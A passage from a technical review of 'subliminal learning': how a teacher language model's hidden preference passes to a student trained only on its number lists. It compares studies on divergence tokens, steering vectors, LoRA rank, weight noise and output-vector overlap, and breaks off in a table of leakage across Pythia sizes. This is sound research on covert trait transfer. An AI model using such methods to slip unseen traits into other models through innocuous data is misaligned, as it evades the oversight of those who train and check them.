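where $\bar{y}$ holds each token's share of the training data and $\bar{p}$ is the student's average prediction. Shuffling leaves $\bar{y}$ exactly as it was and should change $\bar{p}$ only slightly. In Madl's experiment with random text, a single shift of the hidden state accounted for nearly all the leakage. If the owl experiment worked that way too, shuffled lists should transfer the preference almost as well as the originals. Shuffled lists also teach the student to expect no pattern, which might disturb the transfer for some other reason, but the simplest reading is that the student learns from which number the teacher writes in which context.

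### Divergence tokens

In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues looked for the positions that carry the preference by comparing the teacher with teachers that had other biases. Given the same preceding text, these teachers usually predict the same next token. They disagree at roughly 5–18% of positions, and the paper calls the tokens there *divergence tokens*. A student whose training loss covered only the divergence tokens still acquired the preference, while a student whose loss covered only the other tokens acquired little or none of it. This fits the shuffling result, because a number that distinguishes one teacher from another in one context may not do so in another.

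Divergence tokens do not by themselves refute entanglement. An owl-loving teacher might write "087" where a cat-loving one writes something else, so entangled numbers could often be divergence tokens. Two other tests by Schrodi and colleagues are more direct evidence against the hypothesis. The student still picked up the preference without the entangled numbers, and also when the teacher always wrote its most likely token. Zur and colleagues had supposed that small increases in improbable numbers add up over many samples, but a teacher that always picks its top token never writes an improbable number. Schrodi and colleagues' conclusion covers *global* entanglement, presumably a link that holds in every context. A link that exists only in some contexts would be harder to find and remove.

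They also found that fine-tuning a single early layer was enough for transfer. This shows where a student can store the preference, but it does not rule out overlapping output vectors as the route, since preferences also leaked in Madl's experiments when he trained only the layers below the output layer.

The transfer was also fragile. Rewording the prompts that asked for number lists usually suppressed it, even when the same biased teacher answered them. Mixing lists from Qwen and Gemma teachers with the same favourite usually suppressed it too. If particular numbers carried the preference wherever they appeared, rewording the prompts should matter much less.

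### Transfer without a bottleneck

The most direct evidence that subliminal learning does not need a narrow output layer comes from a small image classifier. Chauhan and Shah trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits using ten of its 13 outputs, and left the other three untrained. A student that started from the same random weights as the teacher then learned to match those three spare outputs, with only random noise as input. Afterwards the student recognized 54.3% of real digits, compared with 10% by chance, although its ten digit outputs had never been trained.

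This network has a width of 512 and only 13 outputs, so it has no softmax bottleneck, but the output layer still mattered. In one set of runs, freezing the student's first layer cut its accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, while freezing the output layer left it at 38.2%, a drop within the noise. In another set, giving the student a new random output layer cut accuracy from 64.3% to 9.3%. The student therefore needs the same output vectors as the teacher, but those vectors do not need to be crowded together. The student learns hidden states that resemble the teacher's, and the shared output layer turns them into digits.

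A student language model has a harder task because it sees only the numbers the teacher happened to write, not the teacher's exact outputs. The classifier experiment shows that subliminal learning can occur without a bottleneck, but a bottleneck may still contribute to it in language models.

### A shift in the hidden states

A *steering vector* is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns such a vector from the teacher. They measured two average shifts over a set of prompts $x$:

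$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(\text{love}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral}, x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral}, x) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{neutral}, x)\big]$$

Instructing the original model to love cats shifts its hidden states. Training it on the number lists, without that instruction, also shifts them. The two shifts became closely aligned as training went on.

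Interventions suggest that the alignment matters. When Blank and colleagues removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's hidden states but kept the instruction to love cats, the resulting lists transferred almost none of the preference. Lists from a model with the vector added and no instruction did transfer it. In the trained student, restoring the original model's component along $v_{\text{student}}$ removed more than half of the preference. Some of it remained, so one vector is not the whole explanation, as they acknowledge.

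On this account, the vector changes the teacher's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. A student built from the same model can imitate those choices by learning the same vector, which also makes it favour cats. The numbers and the preference for cats are linked through the layers below the output layer, so the output vectors of "cat" and the numbers need not overlap. This would also explain why preferences rarely pass between different models. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards a trait helped it predict its own biased lists, but steering OLMo-3-7B towards the same trait made it worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

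The account also predicts which preferences transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the student's final preference tended to be stronger when adding the vector to the untrained model had a larger effect (correlation 0.75). Using published results for 16 animals, Velmurugan found a correlation of 0.77 for a steering measure and 0.56 for his output-vector measure. With so few animals, that difference could be due to chance.

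A simpler observation is harder to reconcile with entanglement. Blank and colleagues say that a cat-loving student never names the cat as its least favourite animal. If training had merely raised the logit of "cat", the student should name the cat more often in answer to any question that calls for an animal, including that one. It seems to have acquired a preference for cats, not just a higher probability of writing the word.

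### Random structure in the weights

Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the link between an animal and the numbers is meaningful. A teacher model with a preference for cats might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, or it might write certain numbers more often only because of accidental connections in its weights.

They tested this by adding random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.1-8B:

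$$W \leftarrow W + \sigma \,\mathrm{std}(W)\,\varepsilon$$

Here $W$ is any of the affected weight matrices, $\varepsilon$ is random with variance 1, and $\sigma$ was 0.10 for Gemma and 0.15 for Llama. The same noisy copy served as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken any meaningful connections and add accidental ones. With noise, the student's preference changed 1.9 times as much in Gemma and 1.3 times as much in Llama, averaged over ten random seeds. The noise alone did not significantly change the models' favourite animals.

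The noise probably had its effect through the many layers between the input and output embeddings, where small changes accumulate. It also went into the embedding matrices themselves, but it is unlikely to have worked by making output vectors overlap more. Noise of this size in Llama's output matrix would typically change the cosine between two output vectors by about 0.003, whereas the cosine between two random vectors of that width is typically 0.016.

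Hadley and Gultepe list three possible sources of accidental connections: random starting weights, rounding errors and *feature compression*, in which a model packs more concepts into its hidden states than those states have coordinates. If compression is responsible, width could still matter through the hidden states rather than the rank of the output layer. Their experiment does not distinguish between these sources. It is also only one version of the test, and noisy models might simply be easier to influence.

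Their other results partly conflict with those of Blank and colleagues. When a steering vector had biased the teacher, the student learned a close copy of it. When an instruction had biased the teacher, the student acquired the preference but showed no clear sign of that vector, and training a steering vector directly on the lists did not reliably transfer the preference.

Part of the conflict may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from prompts such as "Tell me about cats", which may not shift the hidden states in the same direction as an instruction to love cats. That choice cannot explain why training a vector directly failed, since that test did not use a vector chosen in advance. Hadley and Gultepe added the trained vector at one layer of each model, and their models differed from those in Blank and colleagues' main experiments. Both groups nonetheless locate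 the transfer in the hidden states rather than in the similarity of output vectors.

### The method of fine-tuning

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with *LoRA*, a method that keeps a weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and learns a low-rank addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

The number $r$ is the rank of the change $BA$, and $\alpha$ scales the size of that change. This rank is unrelated to the rank of the output layer. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students with many values of $r$, each on 10,000 number lists. The results below, for Qwen2.5-7B and a teacher with a preference for wolves, give the share of answers that mentioned a wolf, which was 8.9% before training. Each row is for a different system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), used in both training and testing.

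| System prompt | $r = 2$ | $r = 8$ | $r = 32$ | $r = 128$ | $r = 512$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| "You are Claude…" | 46.0% | 65.6% | 74.4% | 56.5% | 14.4% |
| "You are helpful." | 11.8% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 11.4% | 10.1% |

Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, peaking at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. Fine-tuning all the weights produced no transfer, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models.

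LoRA changed only the attention and feed-forward layers, so the student had the same output layer in every cell of the table. The student's width and output vectors therefore cannot explain why the share ranges from 1% to 74%. They might still be necessary for the effect, with the other settings determining whether it appears.

Nief and colleagues then applied the learned changes at some tokens and not at others. With the "You are Qwen" prompt, applying them only at the token "Qwen" restored most of the preference, while applying them everywhere else produced very little of it. The important changes were in the feed-forward parts of the early layers.

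They also copied the outputs of these parts from the trained student into the untrained model, which had a different system prompt. This transferred the preference at many positions in the text, but not at the last token before the answer. If the student had learned to push the hidden state directly towards the output vector for the animal, copying should have worked best at that last token. The preference seems instead to need later attention layers to carry it forward and turn it into an answer.

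Sources disagree about whether the effect is an artifact of LoRA. The July 2026 post *Subliminal learning happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data*, cited in *Subliminal Steering* (2026), argues that it isn't. Results for Llama 3.1 also differ. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in it, whereas Hadley and Gultepe's Llama-3.1-8B students named the target animal almost every time after training on lists from a prompted teacher. A failure under one set of training settings is therefore weak evidence that a model or method can't show the effect.

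### Measuring the effect of a prompt

In the other half of their evidence, Zur and colleagues prompted a fixed model with a number, so LoRA, divergence tokens and training order have no bearing on it. The main criticism of this half comes from Chauhan (2025), in *The Owl Was Never in the Data*. He paired each of 56 animals with an entangled number in Llama-3.2-1B and checked whether the cosine between their output vectors predicted the size of the effect. The correlation was 0.069 for the cosine and 0.020 for the dot product, which also reflects the vectors' lengths.

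These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. With 56 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.069 is compatible with a true value from about −0.20 to 0.33, which includes the 0.188 that Velmurugan found in a larger model. Chauhan also used numbers already selected for strong effects, which leaves out most of the variation that overlap might explain. Velmurugan compared over a thousand numbers for the same animal, which is a better test of whether overlap determines which numbers work.

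Chauhan's second criticism concerns the ratio used to measure the effect:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{animal} \mid \text{"you love } n\text{"})}{P(\text{animal} \mid \text{no such instruction})}$$

It ranged from 0.1 for dogs to 3,363 for hamsters. Chauhan concluded that 78% of the variation was an artifact, because ratios exaggerate changes in rare answers. That share cannot be right, because his full five-factor regression explained only 73% of the variation. He appears to have read a regression coefficient of −0.783 as a percentage.

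In the later paper, Chauhan and Shah explain more carefully why plotting $\log \rho$ against the baseline log-probability builds in a downward slope: $\log \rho$ is the new log-probability minus the baseline one. The slope would be −1 if the two probabilities were unrelated, and about 0 if the instruction raised the logit of every rare animal equally. They found a slope of −0.545, with baseline probability explaining 69.9% of the variation. When they used the difference between the probabilities instead of the ratio, baseline probability explained only 9.3%.

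Differences in probability have the opposite bias. Multiplying an animal's odds by ten raises a probability of 10% by 43 percentage points, but raises one of 0.001% by less than a hundredth of a point. Switching to differences therefore hides large relative changes among rare animals and does not prove that those changes were artifacts.

The slope of −0.545 suggests that part of the effect could instead come from the instruction flattening the distribution over animals, as sampling at a temperature of about 2.2 would. This would make every rare animal more likely. Only a comparison between different numbers could rule out this explanation.

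Chauhan also reported that 16 of 20 effects appeared only after instruction tuning, although the output vectors barely changed. The later paper found much the same. However, it is more favourable to Zur and colleagues on geometry, describing the geometric mechanism as "largely real" and omitting both the 0.069 and the 78% figures. It gives little support for this judgement, since it includes no new measurement of how well overlap predicts the effect.

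Suggestive evidence comes from an informal study of Llama-3.2-1B that applied the output layer to the hidden states at each layer, a method called the *logit lens*. After an instruction to love an animal, that animal's logit rose steadily through the layers relative to a neutral prompt, by about 0.18 per layer on average. The logits of the supposedly entangled numbers rose by only 0.03 per layer. In published data for ten animals, the change in the number logits also depended mostly on the animal and hardly on the number. An instruction to love peacocks raised all the number logits by about 9, which makes no number more likely relative to the others. The study was brief and assumed that number–animal pairs found by others also held in this model.

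### Which findings contradict entanglement

In the last step of Zur and colleagues' explanation, the numbers give the student its preference. The findings on shuffled lists, missing entangled numbers and greedy decoding all contradict the claim that preferences mainly travel this way, at least if the link is between individual tokens. They do not contradict the earlier step, in which the teacher's preference changes its numbers. Blank and colleagues' results support a general form of that step, since a vector that makes a model prefer cats also changes its numbers.

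The noise and LoRA experiments are less decisive. They show which conditions strengthen or weaken transfer, but overlapping output vectors could still contribute under those conditions. Madl's experiment that removed the overlap is still good evidence that overlap carries preferences between related tokens, and the owl experiments don't contradict it.

Prompting needs its own explanation because a model told to love 23 has the number in its input, where every layer can respond to it, while a student asked for its favourite animal has no number in its input. Velmurugan therefore warns that prompting results do not establish what causes transfer in training. Likewise, evidence that students learn without entangled numbers does not show that numbers and animals are unconnected in a fixed model. A decisive test for training would apply Madl's edit to the owl experiment, removing any overlap between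 the output vectors of "owl" and the number tokens before the student trains. If the student still developed an equally strong preference for owls, this overlap could not be the cause.

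## Whether crowded representations are confined to small models

Wider models should have less crowded representations if crowding comes from having too few dimensions, but extra width may not help if the cause is rare tokens, the optimizer or self-attention. Comparisons across model sizes give some support to both explanations, partly because researchers have measured different vectors.

### Condensation of hidden states

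*Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares small and large models from the same families. Liu, Sun and colleagues use the term *embedding condensation* for hidden states that point in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities close to 1. They call these hidden states "token embeddings", but they are not rows of the input or output matrix. For 100 Wikipedia passages, they computed the average cosine $\mu^{(l)}$ over all pairs of positions in a text at each layer $l$, and then the rank correlation between $\mu^{(l)}$ and the layer number. A correlation of +1 means that the average cosine rises at every layer, and −1 that it falls at every layer.

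In the GPT-2, Qwen1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and BLOOM families, representations condensed less in larger models. In the smallest GPT-2, nearly all cosines between representations in the deep layers were close to 1. The pattern was milder in Qwen3-0.6B. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, the cosines either stayed moderate or rose at first and then gradually fell. The trend was the same on medical texts, film reviews and reading-comprehension passages.

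The rank correlation does not measure how high the cosines are. A model whose average cosine rises steadily from 0.01 to 0.05 scores +1, while one whose average falls steadily from 0.99 to 0.90 scores −1, although the second is far more crowded. The average cosine in the last few layers does measure this, and it showed the same trend, but less clearly.

Godey and colleagues found that models of the same width can also differ, as the smallest GPT-2 and OPT-125M do. The five model families that Liu, Sun and colleagues studied do not include OPT or Pythia.

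### Less condensation at the same width

To separate size from other differences, Liu, Sun and colleagues trained four GPT-2-style models that differed only in the size of their feed-forward layers. The larger models condensed less, which they take as evidence that the link between size and condensation is real. But all four had the same width, so the number of coordinates cannot explain the difference.

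However, the four models were barely trained. They were trained on 1 billion tokens in about 1,900 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.00001, one-sixtieth of the rate for Pythia-160M. Condensation seems to be strongest before training begins. When Liu, Sun and colleagues followed OLMo 3 7B from its random starting weights to the finished model, the correlation started strongly positive, fell during training and ended negative. Larger feed-forward layers might therefore only help a model leave its initial state faster.

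The result for OLMo agrees with a theorem by Geshkovski and colleagues (2025) that hidden states in an idealized transformer tend to cluster at a single point as the number of layers grows. So a model with 7 billion parameters starts out condensed too, and training spreads its hidden states out. But in small Pythia models, the last layer became crowded during training. Both findings can hold if small models first spread out and later collapse. Liu, Sun and colleagues followed only the 7B model during training, so it is unclear whether the condensed small models in their comparison never spread out or spread out and then collapsed.

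Crowding can also persist in the middle layers of a wide model after training. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) measured how evenly the singular values of the hidden states were distributed at each layer. In a standard model with the same width throughout, this measure fell almost to zero in the middle layers. A shortage of coordinates does not easily explain the drop, because a model with narrower middle layers avoided it. A few coordinates with extreme values could be responsible, since one very large singular value is enough to bring the measure close to zero.

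Liu, Sun and colleagues found about as much condensation in Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, as in the original Qwen2.5 models of the same size. A small model can learn from a large one without acquiring its geometry, because distillation trains it to produce the large model's outputs but leaves it free to arrange its hidden states differently.

### The gain from a dispersion loss

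Liu, Sun and colleagues suspect that larger models perform better because they resist condensation. To test this, they added a *dispersion loss* to the usual training loss. With $\theta_{ij}$ as the angle between two hidden states from the same text, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{disp}} = \log \sum_{i \neq j} e^{-\theta_{ij}/(\pi\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{disp}}$$

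They computed the loss at every layer, with $\tau = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. A parallel pair of hidden states then contributes 1 to the sum, a perpendicular pair 0.61 and an opposite pair 0.37, so the loss falls as the vectors spread out.

They first trained four existing models on another 200 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each score below is an average over ten language tests. The scores after further training are also averaged over three random seeds.

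| Model | Before | Ordinary loss | With dispersion loss | Gain from dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.35 | 34.95 | 35.61 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 37.80 | 38.55 | 39.35 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 44.11 | 45.93 | 47.45 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.18 | 54.57 | 55.68 | 1.11 |

The dispersion loss did spread out GPT-2's hidden states, but Liu, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the gains are modest. A gain of 0.66 closes only about a tenth of the gap between the smallest GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL, which scores 40.89. The smallest GPT-2 gained the least, even though it was the most condensed model they describe. Periodically resetting the token vectors, a method other researchers designed for a different purpose, raised that model's score to 35.36, which is not significantly different from the result with the dispersion loss.

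They then trained a model with the architecture of Qwen3-0.6B from scratch on 156 billion tokens of web text. The dispersion loss raised the average score from 34.84 to 36.01. Scores improved on six tests and fell on four. More than half of the overall gain came from a 7.4-point rise on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Liu, Sun and colleagues report no repeated runs for this experiment. Eight of each model's ten scores are whole or half percentages, as they would be if those tests had used 200 questions each. If so, chance could easily produce a difference of about 1 point between two equally good models. The further training of existing models is therefore better evidence that dispersion helps.

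### What remains after removing the shared direction

The average cosine reveals less about hidden states than it seems to. Liu, Sun and colleagues' measure includes the pairing of each vector with itself. With $z_i^{(l)}$ as the hidden state at position $i$ of a text with $N$ positions, it therefore equals the squared length of an average:

$$\mu^{(l)} = \Big\lVert \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{z}_i^{(l)} \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \hat{z}_i^{(l)} = \frac{z_i^{(l)}}{\lVert z_i^{(l)} \rVert}$$

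A high average cosine means that the hidden states share a large common component, but it does not measure how they differ once that component is removed. Abrahao (2026) proves a related result in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*. If $K$ vectors have equal lengths after their mean is subtracted, the average cosine between these centered vectors is exactly $-1/(K-1)$, however they are arranged.

Abrahao instead studied how hidden states vary around their mean in 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He grouped the hidden states by the next token and sorted those tokens into ten categories by how similar their average hidden states were. The total variance then splits exactly into three parts: differences between contexts with the same next token, differences between tokens in the same category, and differences between categories.

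| Model | Contexts with the same next token | Tokens in the same category | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 79.7% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 91.4% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 79.8% | 10.5% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

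Context accounts for 79–91% of the variance in every model except GPT-2 XL, across a hundredfold range of sizes. The proportions hardly changed when Abrahao increased the number of distinct next tokens from about 500 to about 25,000. The share of variance from categories tended to fall with size in Pythia and Qwen2.5 and to rise in GPT-2, but each family has only three to seven models, so these trends are weak evidence. Abrahao concludes that the structure of the text, not the model's capacity, determines the proportions.

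This result is compatible with the finding that small models condense more. Adding the same vector to every hidden state would change the cosines but not the variance, and shrinking all the differences between the states by the same factor would push the cosines towards 1 without changing the proportion of variance in each direction. Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, whose last layers are crowded, look unremarkable in the table. GPT-2 XL resists condensation by Liu, Sun and colleagues' measure, but Abrahao calls it degenerate because its average hidden states for different next tokens lie almost along a single line. Neither measure alone can establish that a model's hidden states are healthy.

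### Overlap that shrinks gradually with width

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that output vectors overlap in models of every size, but less in wider ones. This overlap lets a model represent more features than it has coordinates, which is called *superposition*.

They studied it in a small network that compresses $n$ features into $m$ numbers and then tries to reconstruct them:

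$$h = W^\top x, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Only a few features are active in any input $x$, and some are active more often than others. With strong weight decay, the network represented the most common features and ignored the rest, so the loss depended on how often the ignored features occurred. When Liu, Liu and Gore instead encouraged all the vectors to have length 1, the network represented every feature, with some overlap between their vectors. The loss was then roughly proportional to $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies.

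The reason is geometric. Activating feature $j$ also adds $W_i \cdot W_j$ to the output for feature $i$, which produces an error proportional to the square of the overlap. For $\nu$ vectors of length 1, some pair must have a squared overlap of at least

$$\frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{\nu - m}{\nu - 1}, \quad \text{or about } \frac{1}{m} \text{ when } \nu \text{ is much larger than } m$$

For Pythia's 50,304 output vectors, the minimum overlap is 0.036 at a width of 768 and 0.015 at 4,096. As the width $m$ grows, overlaps shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$ and their squares in proportion to $1/m$.

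Liu, Liu and Gore found roughly this pattern in the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They also fitted the models' losses with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ does not depend on model size, and obtained $\alpha = 0.91 \pm 0.04$. By this formula, widening a model from 768 to 1,024 coordinates reduces the first term by 23%, and going from 1,024 to 4,096 reduces it by 72%. Nothing special happens at 1,000. This fits the gradual rise in loss that Godey and colleagues saw when they reduced the rank above frozen layers.

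A threshold does appear elsewhere in the theory. At width $m$, at most $m(m+1)/2$ vectors can all have the minimum overlap with one another, so the width must be at least 317 for Pythia's vocabulary and 551 for Qwen3's. At smaller widths, some vectors must overlap more than the minimum. All six models listed earlier are wide enough.

The average squared overlap is limited evidence. It is also about $1/m$ for random vectors, so the pattern does not show that training arranges the output vectors carefully. A large shift common to all output vectors would not shrink with width, so the pattern can hold only where that shift is small or has been subtracted. The average could also fall in wide models while closely related tokens kept overlapping strongly. If every token had 40 close neighbours with a cosine of 0.5 at every width, they would add only 0.0002 to an average that is about 0.0013 for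 random vectors of width 768.

The evidence linking overlapping output vectors to the loss is weaker. The toy network has no transformer layers and doesn't predict text, and the real models get deeper as they get wider. Liu, Liu and Gore acknowledge that the first term in their formula must combine the effects of width and depth. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss is also roughly inversely proportional to depth. The exponent of 0.91 is therefore consistent with Liu, Liu and Gore's theory but does not establish that the overlap causes the loss.

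### Newer small models

The late decline could be specific to Pythia, a model family from 2023. SmolLM2, a more recent family from Hugging Face, is a natural test. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), the 135M model trained on 2 trillion tokens and the 360M model on 4 trillion. Both models' hidden states have fewer than 1,000 coordinates. The 135M model saw nearly 15,000 tokens per parameter, about eight times as many as Pythia-160M.

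*Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (2026) reports a final accuracy of 64.4% on ARC-Easy for SmolLM2-135M, compared with 46.5% for Pythia-160M at its best checkpoint. A narrow model can therefore score well above the level at which Pythia-160M began to decline. But SmolLM2's developers filtered its training text for educational value, and a final score doesn't show whether an earlier checkpoint was better.

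Nobody appears to have published a test of late decline in the small SmolLM2 models, but one could be run on Hugging Face's *SmolLM2-135M Intermediate Checkpoints*, which provides a checkpoint for about every 250 billion tokens. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) examined checkpoints of the small SmolLM2 models to see how far training compresses their representations. It found little meaningful compression and attributes this partly to the late start of the checkpoints.

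Because the public checkpoints start late, they would also be of limited use for testing whether performance declines during training. In the small Pythia models, accuracy dropped after roughly 20 to 210 billion tokens. If SmolLM2-135M declined on the same schedule, the drop would come before its first public checkpoint, and the public checkpoints could show only whether performance recovered.

Checkpoints from the middle of a run also understate what a model could do at that point. *EvoLM* (2025) compared models trained for 20 or 40 billion tokens with checkpoints taken at the same points in a run of 160 billion. The checkpoints, unlike the dedicated models, had not completed their learning-rate schedules, and they consistently did worse. Steady improvement across SmolLM2's checkpoints would therefore not rule out saturation, because its developers lowered the learning rate only in the last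 20% of training, which benefits the final model but not the earlier checkpoints. A fairer test would briefly continue training from each earlier checkpoint with a similar decrease in learning rate and compare the results.

The closest published evidence comes from Kulkarni and colleagues, who trained models with as few as 4 million parameters outside the token matrices on up to 128 billion tokens, or about 32,000 tokens per parameter. They report that performance remained stable. So neither narrowness nor a very large number of tokens per parameter is enough to make performance decline late in training, at least in models of this design.

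### Separating width from other differences

Released models of different widths also differ in several other ways:

| Models | Width | Layers | Parameters | Input and output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL | 768 and 1,600 | 12 and 48 | 124M and 1.5B | both tied |
| Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-32B | 1,024 and 5,120 | 28 and 64 | 0.6B and 32B | tied and untied |
| Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B | 512 and 4,096 | 6 and 32 | 70M and 6.9B | both untied |

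The number of parameters is a better candidate than depth for explaining why larger models condense less, because enlarging the feed-forward layers reduced condensation at a fixed width. Depth probably does not explain it, since in theory extra layers should increase condensation. Weight tying, which Machina and Mercer proposed as the cause, may contribute to the contrast between the two Qwen3 models. It cannot explain the trend in GPT-2, whose models tie their weights at every size.

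The number of training tokens per parameter also changes with model size. All the Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so the 70M model saw about 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the 6.9B model. Kulkarni and colleagues found that their models trained on more tokens had output layers with a higher effective rank. However, they kept the number of steps constant, so more tokens also meant larger batches, which raise the effective rank on their own. Batch size had little effect on the effective rank of their larger models, so poorly chosen training settings could produce a collapsed output layer in a small model but not in a large one.

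Isolating width would take at least three models, because widening a layer also adds parameters. A standard transformer layer has about $4d^2$ weights for attention and $2df$ for the feed-forward part, where $f$ is the feed-forward size. The following three designs would separate the effects:

| Width ($d$) | Feed-forward size ($f$) | Weights per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,096 | 5.2 million |
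| 512 | 11,264 | 12.6 million |
| 1,024 | 4,096 | 12.6 million |

Of the three models, the first two have the same width but different feed-forward sizes, so comparing them would show how much feed-forward size matters by itself. The last two have equally large layers but different widths. All three would need the same depth, tokenizer, training text and batch size, as well as untied input and output embeddings. Each would also need its own tuned learning rate and several random seeds. Researchers would compare the shared component of the hidden states and the variation that remains after removing it.

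A test that needs less compute could use the eight models that Godey and Artzi trained with output layers of different ranks but otherwise identical layers. If the final hidden states were equally crowded at every rank, the narrowness of the output layer could not be the cause of the crowding.

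## Whether token-preference effects fade in wider models

If token-preference effects come from a shortage of coordinates, they should weaken as models get wider, because extra width lets output vectors overlap less. A short calculation shows that the unavoidable overlap is small even in narrow models.

### How much overlap width forces

Scale all $V$ output vectors to length 1 and put the cosine between every pair into a $V \times V$ matrix $G$. Each diagonal entry is 1, so the eigenvalues of $G$ add up to $V$. At most $d$ of them are nonzero, because the vectors have $d$ coordinates. The squared entries of $G$ add up to the same total as the squared eigenvalues, and that total is smallest when $d$ eigenvalues all equal $V/d$. It is therefore at least $V^2/d$. Subtracting the $V$ diagonal entries and averaging over the other $V(V-1)$ shows that the minimum Liu, Liu and Gore give for the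 largest overlap also applies to the root-mean-square cosine:

$$c_{\text{rms}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{V-d}{d\,(V-1)}}$$

With Pythia's vocabulary, the minimum overlap is 0.044 at a width of 512, 0.031 at 1,024 and 0.015 at 4,096. Vocabulary size hardly matters once it is much larger than the width. For example, Qwen3-0.6B has three times the vocabulary of Pythia-410M but the same minimum, 0.031. Randomly drawn vectors come within a few per cent of these values, so vectors don't need to be carefully arranged to keep overlap near the minimum.

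The overlap between entangled tokens appears to be much larger than the forced minimum. Madl does not report the cosines themselves, but the neighbours that a token had in both Pythia-410M and its separately trained sibling had cosines about 0.1 higher than those it had in only one. That gap alone is three times the forced minimum. If the output vectors were random, a token's 40 nearest neighbours would all have cosines between roughly 0.10 and 0.13, a range too narrow to contain such a gap.

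Strong overlap more plausibly comes from the training text. *Probability Signature* (2025) reproduced the high similarities among both input and output vectors from statistics of how tokens occur in the training data. Tokens such as "/a", "/b" and "/c" had similar input vectors because largely the same tokens follow them. The exception was "/e", which never occurred in the data.

The limit also applies only to the average over all pairs, so a particular animal's vector need not overlap with any particular number's. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,110 number tokens, whose vectors span at most 1,110 of its 4,096 dimensions. That leaves at least 2,986 dimensions in which the vectors for "owl" and every other animal could be perpendicular to all the number vectors. In a model of width 1,024, the same number of vectors could span the whole space, and some overlap might then be unavoidable.

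### How small overlaps add up

A single overlap of 0.03 passes on only 3% of a rise in another token's logit, if the two vectors have equal length. But a change to the hidden state usually favours many tokens at once. If it moves by $\varepsilon$ along the vector of each token in a set $S$, all of length 1, the logit of another token $a$ changes by

$$\Delta z_a = \varepsilon \sum_{j \in S} \cos(w_a, w_j)$$

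Suppose $S$ contains 100 tokens that have a cosine of 0.03 with "owl" and with one another. The logit of each token in $S$ rises by $3.97\varepsilon$, and the logit of "owl" rises by $3\varepsilon$, which is 76% as much. At a cosine of 0.015, the logit of "owl" still rises 60% as much as the others.

A shortage of coordinates does not explain why these overlaps all have the same sign. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel. The change in the logit of "owl" would then typically be about 30% of the rise for the 100 tokens at a width of 1,024 and 16% at 4,096, and it would be negative as often as positive. For the signs to agree, these tokens must share a component that most others lack, since softmax would cancel a component common to the whole vocabulary.

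Madl's experiments suggest that many neighbours contribute together, since leakage kept falling as he left more of them out of the training loss. In another experiment, he started from an ordinary model's predictions instead of a biased teacher's. He added a total probability of 0.2 to one token's neighbours and trained a student on the result, leaving the token itself out of the loss. The student's probability for that token rose from about 0.00007 to 0.07. When he added the same amount to random tokens of similar frequency instead, the token's probability was at or below 0.0002.

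A test that compares one pair of tokens at a time can therefore miss a coupling spread over many tokens. The weak pairwise correlations between animals and numbers do not rule out a larger combined effect.

### Leakage across model sizes

Madl repeated his main experiment with Pythia models of different sizes. In this experiment, the training loss leaves out the teacher's favoured token. The leakage below is the rise in that token's probability minus the average rise for tokens that are about equally common but are not its neighbours.

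| Model | Width | Smallest possible root-mean-square cosine | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 0.044 | 0.02 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.51 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.52 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 0.022 | 0.65 |
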